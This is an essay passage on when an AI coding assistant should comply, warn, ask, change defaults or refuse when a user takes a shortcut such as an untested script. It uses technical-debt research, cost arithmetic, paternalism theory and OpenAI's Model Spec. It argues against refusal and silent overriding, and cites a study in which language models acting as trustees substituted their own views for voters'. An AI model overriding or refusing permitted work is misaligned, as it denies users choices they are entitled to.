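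A yearly savings target can be sensible. Libraries need updating, so a developer might want each year's savings to cover that year's upkeep, although the question didn't mention any. But the target can also hide extreme impatience. If the savings arrive evenly, someone who requires twice the total from a two-year project as from a one-year project gives the second year no weight, because the first year's savings alone must justify the work.

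Sozou's formula fits the same answers. With *k* = 1 and time counted from the one-year project, it also predicts that people will want twice as much from a two-year project as from a one-year project, and five times as much from a five-year one. It seems less likely to explain these developers' answers, because it would mean that only one project in ten lasted nine years beyond the first. Both companies in the first study had products that typically lasted more than ten years.

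The surveys show that many developers want more from longer projects, but they don't show that developers care less about later years, so 70% shouldn't be taken as a typical developer's discount rate. The link with experience is also uncertain, because people with broad experience may have read the question differently. The answers and analysis script are public in Venters (2019), *Dataset and replication package for Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, so anyone could count how many people multiplied by the number of years, but finding out why they did so would require asking them.

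A third study by much of the same group, *It's About Time* (Fagerholm, De los Ríos and colleagues), did include interviews. The researchers gave a revised version of the task to employees of companies in Colombia, Greece and Sweden and got 50 usable sets of answers. Eighteen people favoured earlier benefits, 11 favoured later ones, and 21 were indifferent to the length of the project. In the interviews, people said their real decisions rarely come with figures for effort or the chance of success. One developer found the made-up scenario almost better than real life because it at least included numbers. For users like E, then, the estimate of p may be a bigger source of error than any dislike of waiting.

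### How large the later cost is now

The 20 hours in the example are invented, and good measurements of the real figure are scarce. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* found that researchers usually infer how maintainable code is from automatic checks, without measuring the work people later do on it.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with changes in 1,380 similar projects over the same months. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic checks rose by 30% and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%, and both stayed up.

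The researchers also estimated how much such problems slow a project. Their coefficient implies that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines it adds in the following month by about 39%. (They report 64.5%, which seems to be an error in converting from logarithms.) If the 39% figure is right, the 42% rise in complexity would cut output by about 22%. But much of the rise came from projects getting bigger. Allowing for that growth, Cursor raised complexity by about 9%, which would cut output by only 6%.

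He et al. doubt that technical debt explains why the early gain vanished, because complexity would have had to rise roughly fourfold to cancel it. They think many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and used it less. Lines of code are also a poor measure of hours of work, and the tools have changed a great deal since early 2025.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the second phase, new participants extended programs from the first phase without AI help. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used an assistant. But the original developers who used an assistant wrote the code together with it, so they may have understood the code better than someone who clicks "accept" after a minute.

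Results are worse when agents maintain the code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four leading models on pairs of changes, the second building on the first. Building on an agent's code lowered the success rate more often than building on a human's did, though the effect varied with the model and the task. Standard measures of maintainability didn't explain the difference well. The clearest sign of the problem in the code was that agents had subtly changed how the program behaved. This suggests that counts of code smells, like those of Liu and colleagues, may miss some of what makes agent code harder to build on.

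Some of the cost may come from code that is already broken. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) studied agents that keep building on their own earlier changes. Two-thirds of the projects they inherited this way already failed earlier tests. Where tests exist, a user can find these failures the same day by running them, and needn't accept them as a risk.

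Together, these studies don't support any single value of C. The right value probably depends on who will maintain the code and whether anyone understood it when it was added. Someone in E's position would do better to look at how long similar scripts took to change last time.

### Whether better AI will make repair cheaper

Many developers have a new argument for shortcuts, which is that next year's AI will clean up the mess. If better tools cut the 20 hours to 8, the break-even probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.63. Even G, whose code has a 60% chance of surviving, would then come out slightly ahead.

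This argument has some merit. Coding agents can already find the relevant code, change several files and test the result. *Agents and Acquiring Debt* (willowbl00, 2026) observes that rewrites teams once considered unaffordable now seem affordable. Anderson and colleagues also expect clearing technical debt to become an important use of AI, though they think the risks will remain.

But better tools also reduce the time the shortcut saves. If an agent can do the careful version today for 1 extra hour instead of 5, and the later repair takes 4 hours instead of 20, the break-even probability is still 0.25. Only the improvement between now and next year favours waiting. A user who compares next year's repair time with last year's time for the careful version is counting the improvement in repairs but ignoring the improvement in careful work.

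Better tools also can't recover information that nobody wrote down. An agent can read the script and explain what it does, but it may not be able to tell why it drops certain rows. willowbl00 calls this gap comprehension debt and thinks it carries a higher interest rate than ordinary technical debt. Hasty repairs can add to it, because they change code that other people rely on and leave more code that nobody has understood. An easy repair next year also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a leak of customers' details.

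Someone still has to order the repair. Anderson and colleagues report that most organisations spend less than a fifth of their technology budget on reducing technical debt. Lower costs may change that, but a team that never cleans up now should have a reason to expect that it will later.

It therefore helps to split the later work into parts. Suppose 14 of the 20 hours are rewriting and testing, which next year's tools will do in a quarter of the time, and the other 6 are asking colleagues why the script drops those rows. The total falls to 9.5 hours and the break-even probability rises to about 0.53, so G should still refuse. If G spends two minutes today writing a comment that explains the dropped rows, the 6 hours disappear too. The remaining 3.5 hours are fewer than the 5 saved, so as long as the script does no damage in the meantime, the shortcut is worth taking even if the script is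 certain to survive.

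## Recognising deliberate throwaway work

User A accepts the untested script because A plans to delete it once it has merged the lists. If A does delete it, nobody will have to change it, and five more hours of careful work would have been wasted. A thinks there is a one in ten chance that the script will survive, and the shortcut is justified if that chance is below one in four. A therefore doesn't need to be certain of deleting the script, but a vague intention to delete it wouldn't be enough.

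### When low quality is the right target

The comparison between shortcuts and debt comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992). Shipping unpolished code is like borrowing, because it speeds up development as long as the team soon repays the debt with a rewrite. Until then, every minute that programmers spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest. Code that nobody works on again therefore accrues no interest, however bad it is. A's plan also ends the debt faster than a rewrite would, because deleting a file takes a second.

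A rough version can also be worth building for what it teaches. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, on the C2 Wiki, Cunningham later explained that a team pays interest when its program no longer matches its current understanding of the subject. *Technical Debt Quadrant* (Fowler, 2009) mentions Fred Brooks's suggestion that projects plan to build a system, throw it away and build it again. Fowler agrees that it can take a year of programming to learn what the design should have been, but thinks the plan is hard to sell to whoever is paying. It should be easier to sell when an AI assistant can produce the first version in an afternoon.

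The same reasoning applies to a single feature. According to *What is technical debt* (2015), by the US government software team 18F, developers need to finish an experimental feature only if they keep it, and they can then use what they learned from the experiment. Suppose a rough version takes 3 hours, a proper one takes 10, and there is a 30% chance that the team will want to keep the feature. Building the rough version first takes 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 hours on average, and it saves time whenever the chance of keeping the feature is below 70%. This assumes that the team builds the proper version if it keeps the feature. If it keeps the rough one, it has taken an ordinary shortcut.

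Fowler also classifies technical debt by whether it is prudent or reckless, and by whether it is deliberate or inadvertent. He thinks this is more useful than asking whether a mess counts as debt at all. Another programmer, known as Uncle Bob, had argued that a mess made through ignorance shouldn't count, because people take on debt knowingly. A team that weighs an earlier release against the extra work it will cause later takes on prudent, deliberate debt. A team that knows better but goes "quick and dirty" is usually reckless, in Fowler's view, because people underestimate how soon good design starts to save time. A team that knows nothing about design takes on reckless, inadvertent debt. Even excellent teams end up with prudent, inadvertent debt when they learn what they should have built.

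A's choice is deliberate, and it is prudent if the chance that the code will survive is about one in ten, as A estimates. If the chance is really one in two, A is being reckless, like user G, who also underestimated it. Knowing that A chose deliberately isn't enough to show that the choice was prudent, since anyone can say they plan to delete something. D's debt is inadvertent, because D never noticed the missing tests.

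### Sorting projects by what could go wrong

Many people who build software with AI say they check it more carefully when more is at stake. *Good Vibrations* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) examines vibe coding, in which people review the code only lightly. It draws on 134 posts and more than 5,000 comments from Reddit and LinkedIn, and on interviews with 11 people who had tried it. People described using it for weekend projects, prototypes and personal tools. One commenter had about five tools running on their own computer that all solved problems, though none was "remotely shippable". Another in the same discussion advised more thought as soon as a project involves passwords, data or other people's time.

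Pimenova and colleagues didn't count how often each view came up, and people may describe their habits online as more careful than they are. Some interviewees had also used vibe coding for more than hobbies. One with no programming experience had used it for a company website, and another was developing company products.

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of 266 sources, including research papers, blogs and videos. Of the 110 that discussed where people use vibe coding, 56 described prototypes or other early work and 43 described production use, with 17 describing both. Twenty sources advised when to avoid vibe coding, but none had tested that advice.

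Siddeeq and colleagues found mentions of testing or human review in 35 of 41 sources on production use (85%) and in 55 of 63 others (87%), excluding sources about AI-assisted programming in general. If people check more when the stakes are higher, the production sources might be expected to mention checks more often. But the researchers caution that the comparison is weak evidence, because most sources mention checks whatever the setting. They also didn't record whether people adjust their checking to the intended use. So the evidence that developers sort projects in this way comes mostly from their own accounts.

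The people in these discussions mainly sort code by stakes rather than by how long it will last. The five personal tools are low-stakes, but their owner keeps using them, so they aren't throwaway work. A script that emails ten thousand customers might run only once and still do a lot of harm. A's plan to delete the script is a reason to expect little maintenance, but it doesn't make the script safe to run.

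### Whether temporary code goes away

Programmers often flag their own shortcuts in comments, such as "TODO: insufficiently tested". Researchers call these shortcuts self-admitted technical debt. These programmers resemble A more than D, because they know about the problem and many presumably mean to deal with it.

*An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado et al., 2017) tracked comments in five open-source projects in which developers admitted to technical debt. Most were eventually removed, usually by the person who wrote them. The median comment lasted about 18 to 172 days, depending on the project, but earlier research had found some that lasted more than ten years.

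*An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types of Technical Debt* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also measured how many flagged shortcuts developers removed, this time in seven deep-learning frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. It covered about 17,000 shortcuts, all introduced at least a year before the latest stable release. It reports an average removal rate of 65%, but this average gives rare kinds of shortcut as much weight as common ones. Weighting each kind by how often it occurred gives a rate of about 75%, ranging from 41% in Caffe to 92% in Deeplearning4j.

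That leaves a quarter still in place, which is also the break-even probability for A's script. If A were only as likely to delete the script as a typical flag in these frameworks is to be removed, A would gain nothing on average from the shortcut.

The comparison is rough, because developers often remove a flag by fixing the shortcut rather than throwing the code away, and that takes the kind of work A hopes to avoid. In *Was self-admitted technical debt removal a real removal*, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) found that between 20% and 50% of the comments removed from five Java projects had disappeared by accident. This can happen when someone deletes the file that contains the comment, which is closer to what A has in mind.

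It also matters whether removing the code depends on someone else. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that developers removed 77% of flagged design problems on average, but only 48% of workarounds for problems in other projects' software, probably because a workaround has to stay until someone else fixes the underlying problem. A plan to delete code "once the new system arrives" has the same weakness.

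For AI-written code, the largest set of figures comes from the commit study by Liu and colleagues (a different team), in which 22.7% of the tracked issues were still present. The share was 21% for issues less than three months old, 28% for three to six months, 19% for six to nine months and 23% for anything older, so it didn't fall consistently with age.

The figures suggest that most cleanup happens early or not at all, since steady cleanup would have made the oldest issues by far the least likely to survive. However, the groups also differ in which tools people were using at the time. Individual cases vary widely. A maintainer of one project removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it, and a bug that Devin added to another project lasted 42 days. A web request with no time limit, which Devin added to a third project in December 2024, was still there when the researchers checked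 in 2026.

The 22.7% figure describes a different kind of code from A's script, so it isn't a good estimate of the chance that the script will survive. Liu and colleagues included only projects with at least 100 stars, which work like public bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub. This cut 587,118 candidate projects to 12,770, or about 2%. One-off scripts rarely collect 100 stars, and many never leave their author's computer, so the filter leaves out most disposable code.

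The study also tracked individual issues rather than whole scripts. An issue counts as resolved whether someone fixes it and keeps the script for years or deletes the file, so the figure doesn't separate repaired code from discarded code. A surviving issue may also cause no problems. An unused variable does little harm, and Fowler points out that even real technical debt may not be worth fixing in code that people rarely change.

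None of these studies followed code that its author had promised to delete, so A has to base the estimate of one in ten on the details of A's own case.

### Signs that work is really throwaway

An assistant can start by checking whether the user's stated purpose has an end, as it should if the work is throwaway. The need to "merge these lists for this afternoon's meeting" ends with the meeting, but a request to "keep these lists up to date" is ongoing. This is often clear from the request, before the user mentions deleting the code.

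The code should also be isolated from live systems. A script that runs on the user's own computer and uses copies of the data is easy to delete, because no other person or program depends on it. A file in a shared project is harder to delete, even if its name includes "temporary", because a colleague may build on it. Some users can't judge whether their code is isolated. A shop owner who doesn't program may call a booking site a trial without realising that strangers can already reach it.

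A deletion date is more convincing if it is soon and under the user's control. Automatic deletion is even more convincing, for example if the script sits in a folder that the computer empties every Friday. Suggesting automatic deletion is also an easy test, because someone who hesitates to let the script disappear on Friday probably expects to need it again.

A specific person should be responsible for deleting the code. In the deep-learning frameworks, the person who introduced a design shortcut was the one who removed it in only about half of cases on average, and in a third of cases in TensorFlow. Other people sometimes clean up, but they first have to find the code and be confident that nobody needs it. "I'll delete it on Friday" is therefore stronger evidence than "we'll get rid of it at some point".

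Finally, the code should leave no lasting side effects. Deleting a script doesn't unsend an email, reverse a payment or restore a database record. Lasting effects are easy to overlook in A's example, where the script drops some rows without recording why and the merged list may stay in use long after the script is deleted.

Suppose skipping the tests raises the chance of losing real customers from the list by 5 percentage points, and tracing and restoring them later would take 80 hours. That adds 4 expected hours to the 2 that A already expects, so A can now expect to lose 6 hours by taking the shortcut and save only 5. If A keeps copies of the original lists, the repair might take 4 hours instead of 80. The extra expected loss then falls to 0.2 hours, and the shortcut is worthwhile again.

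These signs don't count equally. A script that deletes itself hardly needs an owner, but a lasting side effect can make a shortcut a bad idea even if every other sign is good.

### One script that passes and one that fails

Suppose a user, A, asks for a script to count how many different customers a company's two shops have, for a meeting that afternoon. Another user, H, asks for a similar script to combine the shops' customer records every night until the company gets a new customer system. Both call their script temporary.

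| Sign | A's script | H's script |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One number for one meeting | A nightly job |
| Isolation | Copies of the lists on A's laptop | The company's server and live database |
| Deletion date | Friday | When the new system is ready |
| Owner | A | The team |
| Lasting side effects | None, once A has deleted the merged list too | Changed records, and a welcome email to each new customer |

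A's script passes. One in ten is a reasonable estimate, and A can leave out the tests, explanatory comments and tidy structure that would help someone change the script next year. But the number the script produces still has to be right today, because people at the meeting may act on it. A should spend a few minutes checking some of the merged rows by hand, particularly the ones the script dropped.

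H's script shows none of the signs of deliberate throwaway work. If the new system has a 40% chance of being ready within a year, the script has a 60% chance of still running then. With the same hours as in A's case, H saves 5 hours and should expect 12 hours of later work, even before counting any emails that go to the wrong people. H might still have a good reason to accept, such as a deadline like B's. But then the deadline would justify the shortcut, and H should stop counting on the script being temporary. The deadline also wouldn't settle whether it is fair to let customers bear some of the risk.

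The two scripts could contain almost the same code, so an assistant that looked only at code quality would have no reason to treat them differently.

### When to judge the work again

A's script can gradually turn into H's. A colleague sees the number at the meeting and asks for a copy of the script. A month later someone wants an updated figure, and somebody else suggests running the script every night. None of these steps feels like a decision to maintain software, but each makes the script harder to delete.

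Any of the following should therefore reopen the judgment:

- A second person starts using the code, so A can no longer delete it without asking.
- Someone deploys it, meaning that they put it on a server or website where other people or programs can rely on it.
- Someone connects it to live data, or lets it send messages or change records.
- A runs it again for a new purpose, or asks an assistant to add a feature.
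- The deletion date passes and the code is still there.
- A leaves the project.

This list follows from the signs above, and nobody has tested it. Siddeeq and colleagues found no source that evaluated the move from prototype to production or any rule for when to allow it.

Accepting the script was a good choice given what A knew then, but the colleague's interest means A has to decide again. Suppose that interest raises the script's chance of survival to one in two, so the expected later work is now 10 hours. Doing the job properly now takes 6 hours, slightly more than at the start because A has to reread the script. A should either do that work or delete the script and tell the colleague why.

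A user who reliably does this can reasonably take many more shortcuts. If the script outlives its purpose, A spends 6 hours on it promptly instead of 20 hours next year, so a one-in-ten chance of this adds an average of 0.6 hours instead of 2. Cunningham similarly considered first versions worth shipping as long as the team repaid the technical debt promptly.

User C gets this kind of choice wrong, because the 6 hours would fall today and the 10 hours later. C's present bias halves the 10 hours to 5, so C leaves the script as it is and may do the same the next time someone finds a use for it. If C says "I'll do it properly if anyone else starts using it", it's worth checking what happened to the last few scripts C called temporary.

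## Choosing between complying, informing, asking and overriding

When the checks suggest that a user may be making a mistake, the assistant still has to decide what to do about it, usually without being sure. The person asking for the script could be user A, who will delete it on Friday, or user D, who hasn't noticed that it has no tests and will probably be running it next year. The assistant has roughly five options, listed here from the least interference to the most:

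1. Comply. The assistant writes the quick script and doesn't mention next year.
2. Comply and mention the cost. It writes the quick script and adds a sentence such as "This has no tests, so changing it next year could take about 20 hours."
3. Ask one question before starting, such as "Will anyone still be using this next year?"
4. Change the default. It starts on the careful version, tells the user so, and switches to the quick one if they ask.
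5. Decline to write the quick script.

The order of the middle options is debatable. Changing the default avoids the delay of asking a question, but a user who reads the reply carelessly may end up doing five hours of careful work they never wanted. Writing the careful version and letting the user believe it is the quick one interferes at least as much as declining, because users can't object to something they don't know about.

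### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. He thinks a bystander could seize the person and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if falling is only a risk, and the person is an adult in a fit state to think, Mill thinks others should warn them and let them cross, because only the person crossing can judge whether their reason is worth the risk.

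The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism, most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Soft paternalism interferes only when the choice isn't really voluntary, for instance because the person doesn't know what they are doing, or when a brief interference is needed to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that the person made knowingly and freely. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, though he doubted that the soft kind should be called paternalism.

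User D is like the person who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, while user B knows the risk and accepts it to meet a deadline. Refusing to write the script would be soft paternalism towards D and hard paternalism towards B, so the five responses don't divide neatly into soft and hard. Mentioning the future cost is soft at most, since it takes a few seconds and leaves the choice to B. Asking a question causes the kind of brief delay that Feinberg allowed. Changing a default is soft paternalism if the user notices the change and can undo it with a brief request, but it moves towards hard paternalism as undoing it takes more effort.

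Declining is hard to defend even in D's case, because an assistant in a conversation nearly always has time to give a warning, which Mill's bystander did not. Once D understands the warning, D either changes course or goes ahead knowingly.

An agent working while the user sleeps is closer to the bystander's position. In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI asks an agent that is unsure what the user wants to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. For the script, that could mean writing the quick version, leaving the original lists untouched, and putting a note about the missing tests where the user will see it in the morning.

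User C is harder to classify, because C's choice is informed but goes against C's own plans. People who disagree about whether that is a mistake will also disagree about whether the choice is fully voluntary. If C wrote the rule that every script needs tests, the assistant can partly avoid the question by reminding C of the rule, because this only repeats C's own instruction.

### Counting the hours

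The five responses can also be compared by how much time they save. Suppose that 20% of the people who ask for a script like this are like D, who loses 13 hours by taking the shortcut, and 80% are like A, who gains 3. If the assistant simply complies, nobody's choice changes. If it makes everyone do the careful version, the average gain per user is

0.2 × 13 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 − 2.4 = 0.2 hours

Now suppose the assistant tells everyone about the later cost, half of the D users change course, and the A users carry on as before. The average gain is

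0.2 × 0.5 × 13 = 1.3 hours

minus the time it takes to read the message. With a minute of reading, telling people is still more than six times as good as overriding them, even though it fails with half of the people who need it. Overriding helps every D user, but nearly all of that benefit goes on the hours it takes from A users.

The other two responses need more assumptions. Users may pay more attention to a question than to a note because the work can't start until they answer, so suppose a question changes the minds of 70% of D users and takes everyone three minutes. Suppose also that 80% of D users stay with a careful default, that 10% of A users accept it by accident, and that reading about it and switching back takes two minutes on average.

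| Response | D users who end up with the careful version | A users who end up with it | Time taken per user | Average gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0% | 0% | None | 0 hours |
| Mention the cost | 50% | 0% | 1 minute | 1.28 hours |
| Ask a question | 70% | 0% | 3 minutes | 1.77 hours |
| Change the default | 80% | 10% | 2 minutes | 1.81 hours |
| Override everyone | 100% | 100% | None | 0.20 hours |

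All these percentages are invented, and the difference between asking and changing the default is too small to mean anything. If 20% of A users went along with the default instead of 10%, the gain from changing it would fall to 1.57 hours. When two responses have such similar gains, it makes sense to choose the one that interferes less.

The assumption that half of D users respond to a note may be too optimistic. In the online light bulb experiment, information changed the choice of about a third of the people who would otherwise have bought incandescents, and in the stores it had no detectable effect. Telling everyone yields about 0.85 hours per user if a third of D users respond, but loses a minute per user if none do.

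Informing users is much safer than overriding them when the assistant doesn't know how many are like D. If *q* is the share of D users, overriding everyone gains 16*q* − 3 hours per user, so it does more harm than good when *q* is below about 19%. At 15%, users lose an average of 0.6 hours each. A one-minute note is worthwhile even if only one user in 390 is like D. The note might frighten some A users into doing careful work they don't need, but it would do more harm than good only if more than half of them reacted that way.

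Overriding looks better when mistakes are common, and it gains more hours than informing people when *q* is above roughly 32%. Suppose the request is for a nightly job on a company's live server, and 80% of the people who make such requests are like D. Overriding them all gains 9.8 hours per user, while informing them with a note gains 5.2. Changing the default gains about 8.2 hours, roughly 1.6 fewer than overriding everyone, but it still lets the other 20% have what they asked for.

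Overriding also looks worse once users have had a warning. Of 100 users in the original example, 20 are like D, and 10 of those change course after reading the warning. That leaves 90 who still want the script, of whom only 10 are making a mistake. Overriding all 90 would save those 10 a total of 130 hours, but the other 80 would lose a total of 240, an average loss of 1.2 hours per user across the 90. An assistant that has warned the user therefore has less reason to refuse than before, unless it can tell that the user didn't read the warning.

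Present bias is a weaker reason to override than ignorance is. C loses only 3 hours by taking the script, so if the 20% were like C instead of D, overriding everyone would lose users an average of 1.8 hours each. More than half of users would have to be like C for overriding everyone to save time on average.

These sums also overstate the benefit of refusing, because they assume that the user then does the careful work. A user whose assistant refuses may instead spend ten minutes getting the same script from another assistant, in which case the refusal only wastes their time.

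### When a warning isn't worth giving

Every warning takes time to read, so the stakes have to be high enough to justify that time. Suppose everything about the script were a hundred times smaller, so that D lost about 8 minutes instead of 13 hours. A note would then save the average user 47 seconds and take a minute to read. With the percentages in the table, a note is worthwhile only if D would lose more than 10 minutes, and a question is better than a note only if D would lose more than 50 minutes. For most small programming choices, the assistant should just do what the user asked.

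Frequent warnings also make people pay less attention to the important ones. Suppose an assistant gives a developer 20 notes a week, one about a choice with as much time at stake as the script and the rest about trivial matters. The developer starts skimming, and the chance that a D user acts on the important note falls from 50% to 10%. That note now saves an average of 16 minutes, but the 20 notes together take 20 minutes to read, so the developer would be better off with no notes. The important note alone would have saved an average of 78 minutes and taken one minute to read.

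OpenAI had a similar concern in 2025. It wanted its models to check with users before costly actions, but warned that repeated confirmations for trivial ones "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". This is a design argument without a measurement, so the fall from 50% to 10% is only an illustration.

Repeating a warning that a user has already ignored is less useful than giving it the first time. The user may have understood it and disagreed, and if they didn't read it, the same sentence in the same place will probably fail again. If the stakes justify another attempt, a question that the user has to answer is more likely to work. Otherwise the assistant should raise the subject again only when something has changed, for example when the user is about to deploy a one-off script to a server.

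### The case for correcting people

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to popularise "nudges", is optimistic about AI that helps people choose. *Brave New World?* (2025) discusses AI-powered "choice engines", which the law might authorise or even require. These could make people better off by supplying missing information and countering behavioural biases. Sunstein is particularly interested in "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves, such as D's 18 expected hours. The earlier *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) suggests that choice engines might save people significant money and time, and protect their health and safety.

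A choice engine for water heaters could estimate what each model would cost a particular household to run, so a household that rarely uses hot water might get different advice from a family of six. Traditional policies, such as banning inefficient heaters, treat both households alike. Sunstein wants these systems to be highly personalised and to leave people largely free to choose, because people care about different things.

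A coding assistant has much the same advantage. The calculation in which overriding did so poorly assumed that every user was treated the same way. If the assistant could identify the D users perfectly and correct only them, the average gain would be 2.6 hours, twice the gain from giving everyone a note. This is the strongest reason to let an assistant use what it knows about a user, and it also makes the accuracy of that knowledge more important.

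In a 2024 draft of *Brave New World?*, Sunstein warned that choice engines might have their own biases, including some that humans don't share, and that self-interested companies might use them to exploit people's ignorance. For example, a company that charges for the amount of text its model produces would earn more from careful scripts than from quick ones, which would give it a reason to inflate the 20-hour estimate. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred its models from pursuing revenue for the company, but a user has no easy way to check whether an estimate is honest.

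Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that a choice engine still steers people towards choices they wouldn't have made on their own, even if it lets them opt out. But telling D about the missing tests also leads D to a different choice, by giving D a reason. The objection is more convincing against changed defaults, which work partly because some people don't bother to switch back. The 10% of A users who accept the careful version by accident haven't learned anything or changed their minds.

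### What the corrector doesn't know

Rizzo and Whitman have argued since *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) that people who want to correct others' choices rarely know enough to do it well. They borrow the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought central planners must fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. In *Hayek's knowledge problem, as applied to new paternalism*, published in the Christian Science Monitor, Whitman lists what a policymaker would have to know: people's true preferences, their biases, and the situations in which those biases show up. Paternalist policies could work with that knowledge, but Rizzo and Whitman think policymakers lack it and often can't get it, because much of it is local and tacit, meaning that it concerns particular circumstances and people may be unable to put it into words.

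They also doubt that the research can fill the gap. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* quotes them asking whether behavioural findings hold in other contexts and whether laboratory results apply "in the wild". Experiments on present bias partly support this doubt, because their estimates of β vary too much for an assistant to apply a published figure to C.

Finally, people who correct others' choices can make mistakes too. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020) reproduces, Rizzo and Whitman predict that policymakers who lack the facts will fall back on rules of thumb and unjustified assumptions. Policymakers presumably also have the same biases as everyone else.

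Sunstein has replied that behavioural policy can, or plausibly could, overcome these problems. Rizzo and Whitman answer in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that generalisations can't settle the dispute and that one has to look at the details.

In the case of the script, the five responses require different amounts of knowledge. To mention a drawback, the assistant needs to know something about the code, such as that it has no tests, and roughly what problems that will cause later, but nothing about the user's preferences. To ask a useful question, it needs to know which fact the answer depends on. To set a good default, it needs to know what most informed people would want in this situation. To decline for the user's own good, it would need to know this user's deadline, plans and tolerance for risk better than the user does.

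The knowledge objection is also weaker against an assistant than against a legislator, because an assistant deals with one person at a time, may have read the whole project, and can ask questions. B can explain the deadline in one sentence, while a law covers thousands of developers whose deadlines the lawmakers will never hear about. But B may not think to mention it, and some of what B knows is hard to state, such as how a customer will react to a late delivery. The objection is therefore weak against informing and asking, moderate against defaults, and strong against refusal.

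### What happens when models judge long-term interests

An experiment with simulated voters gives some idea of which assumptions a language model uses when it lacks facts about a person. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who votes as constituents would, from a trustee, who votes for what the trustee thinks is best for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models play both roles.

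The researchers used GPT-4o to write 100 biographies of fictional Americans with varied backgrounds. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be under a "yes" and under a "no" in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores, using a discount factor that could give later periods less weight or nearly equal weight, and took the option with the higher total as the trustee's vote. They also tried a simpler version with one short-term score and one long-term score. Separately, they asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning any voter.

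Some of the policies, such as restricting carbon emissions and vaccinating schoolchildren, had strong expert support. On average across the models, 75% of the fictional voters supported restricting emissions when the models acted as delegates. When the models acted as trustees with a long-term view, support rose to nearly 100%.

On policies that experts disagree about, such as raising the minimum wage or increasing immigration, the long-term trustees moved towards the models' own opinions. The share of votes that matched the model's default view rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average. However, some models moved away from their own view on a few policies.

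The change was much larger for some voters than for others. On the contested policies, 19% of the votes that the models predicted for Republicans matched the models' own views, compared with 62% of the votes the models cast on their behalf as trustees. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% for people earning over $100,000.

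Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but show more bias on open ones. But the models' own views agreed with the experts on every settled policy, so a model that simply replaced each voter's opinion with its own would produce both results. We can't tell from the experiment whether the trustees reasoned their way to the expert view or just defaulted to their own.

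Other reasons for caution are that the voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served their interests, that the models are now old, and that the study did not involve code. Still, a coding assistant could plausibly make a similar mistake. If a model has learned that good code has tests and is asked to judge what is best for A in the long run, it may answer that A needs tests because it would give that answer for any user. This does less harm when the user's situation is more typical, but A's is unusual because the script will be gone by Friday.

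The trustee's discount factor also matters. A trustee that counts all six periods equally sides with the neutralist in the dispute over time preference, so it would overrule F, who consistently gives next year half weight. Fulay and colleagues recommend telling users when a system acts as a trustee.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI companies have had to take positions on these questions in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from OpenAI, explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom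 America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the most relevant passage, in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. One is a model that follows instructions literally or "optimizes for immediate approval", which fails people in situations they didn't anticipate. The other is a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants and so substitutes its own judgment for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. The first two would help D, and the third might help C.

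In one of OpenAI's examples, which is very close to C's case, a user might recognise on reflection that a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz sums this up as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. So even if an assistant is confident that C will wish the script had tests, it should leave the choice to C.

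Under a similar rule in the 2025 version, the assistant could politely push back when a request went against the user's interests but should respect their final decision. In its example of a changed default, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant asks whether it can archive them instead so that the user can get them back.

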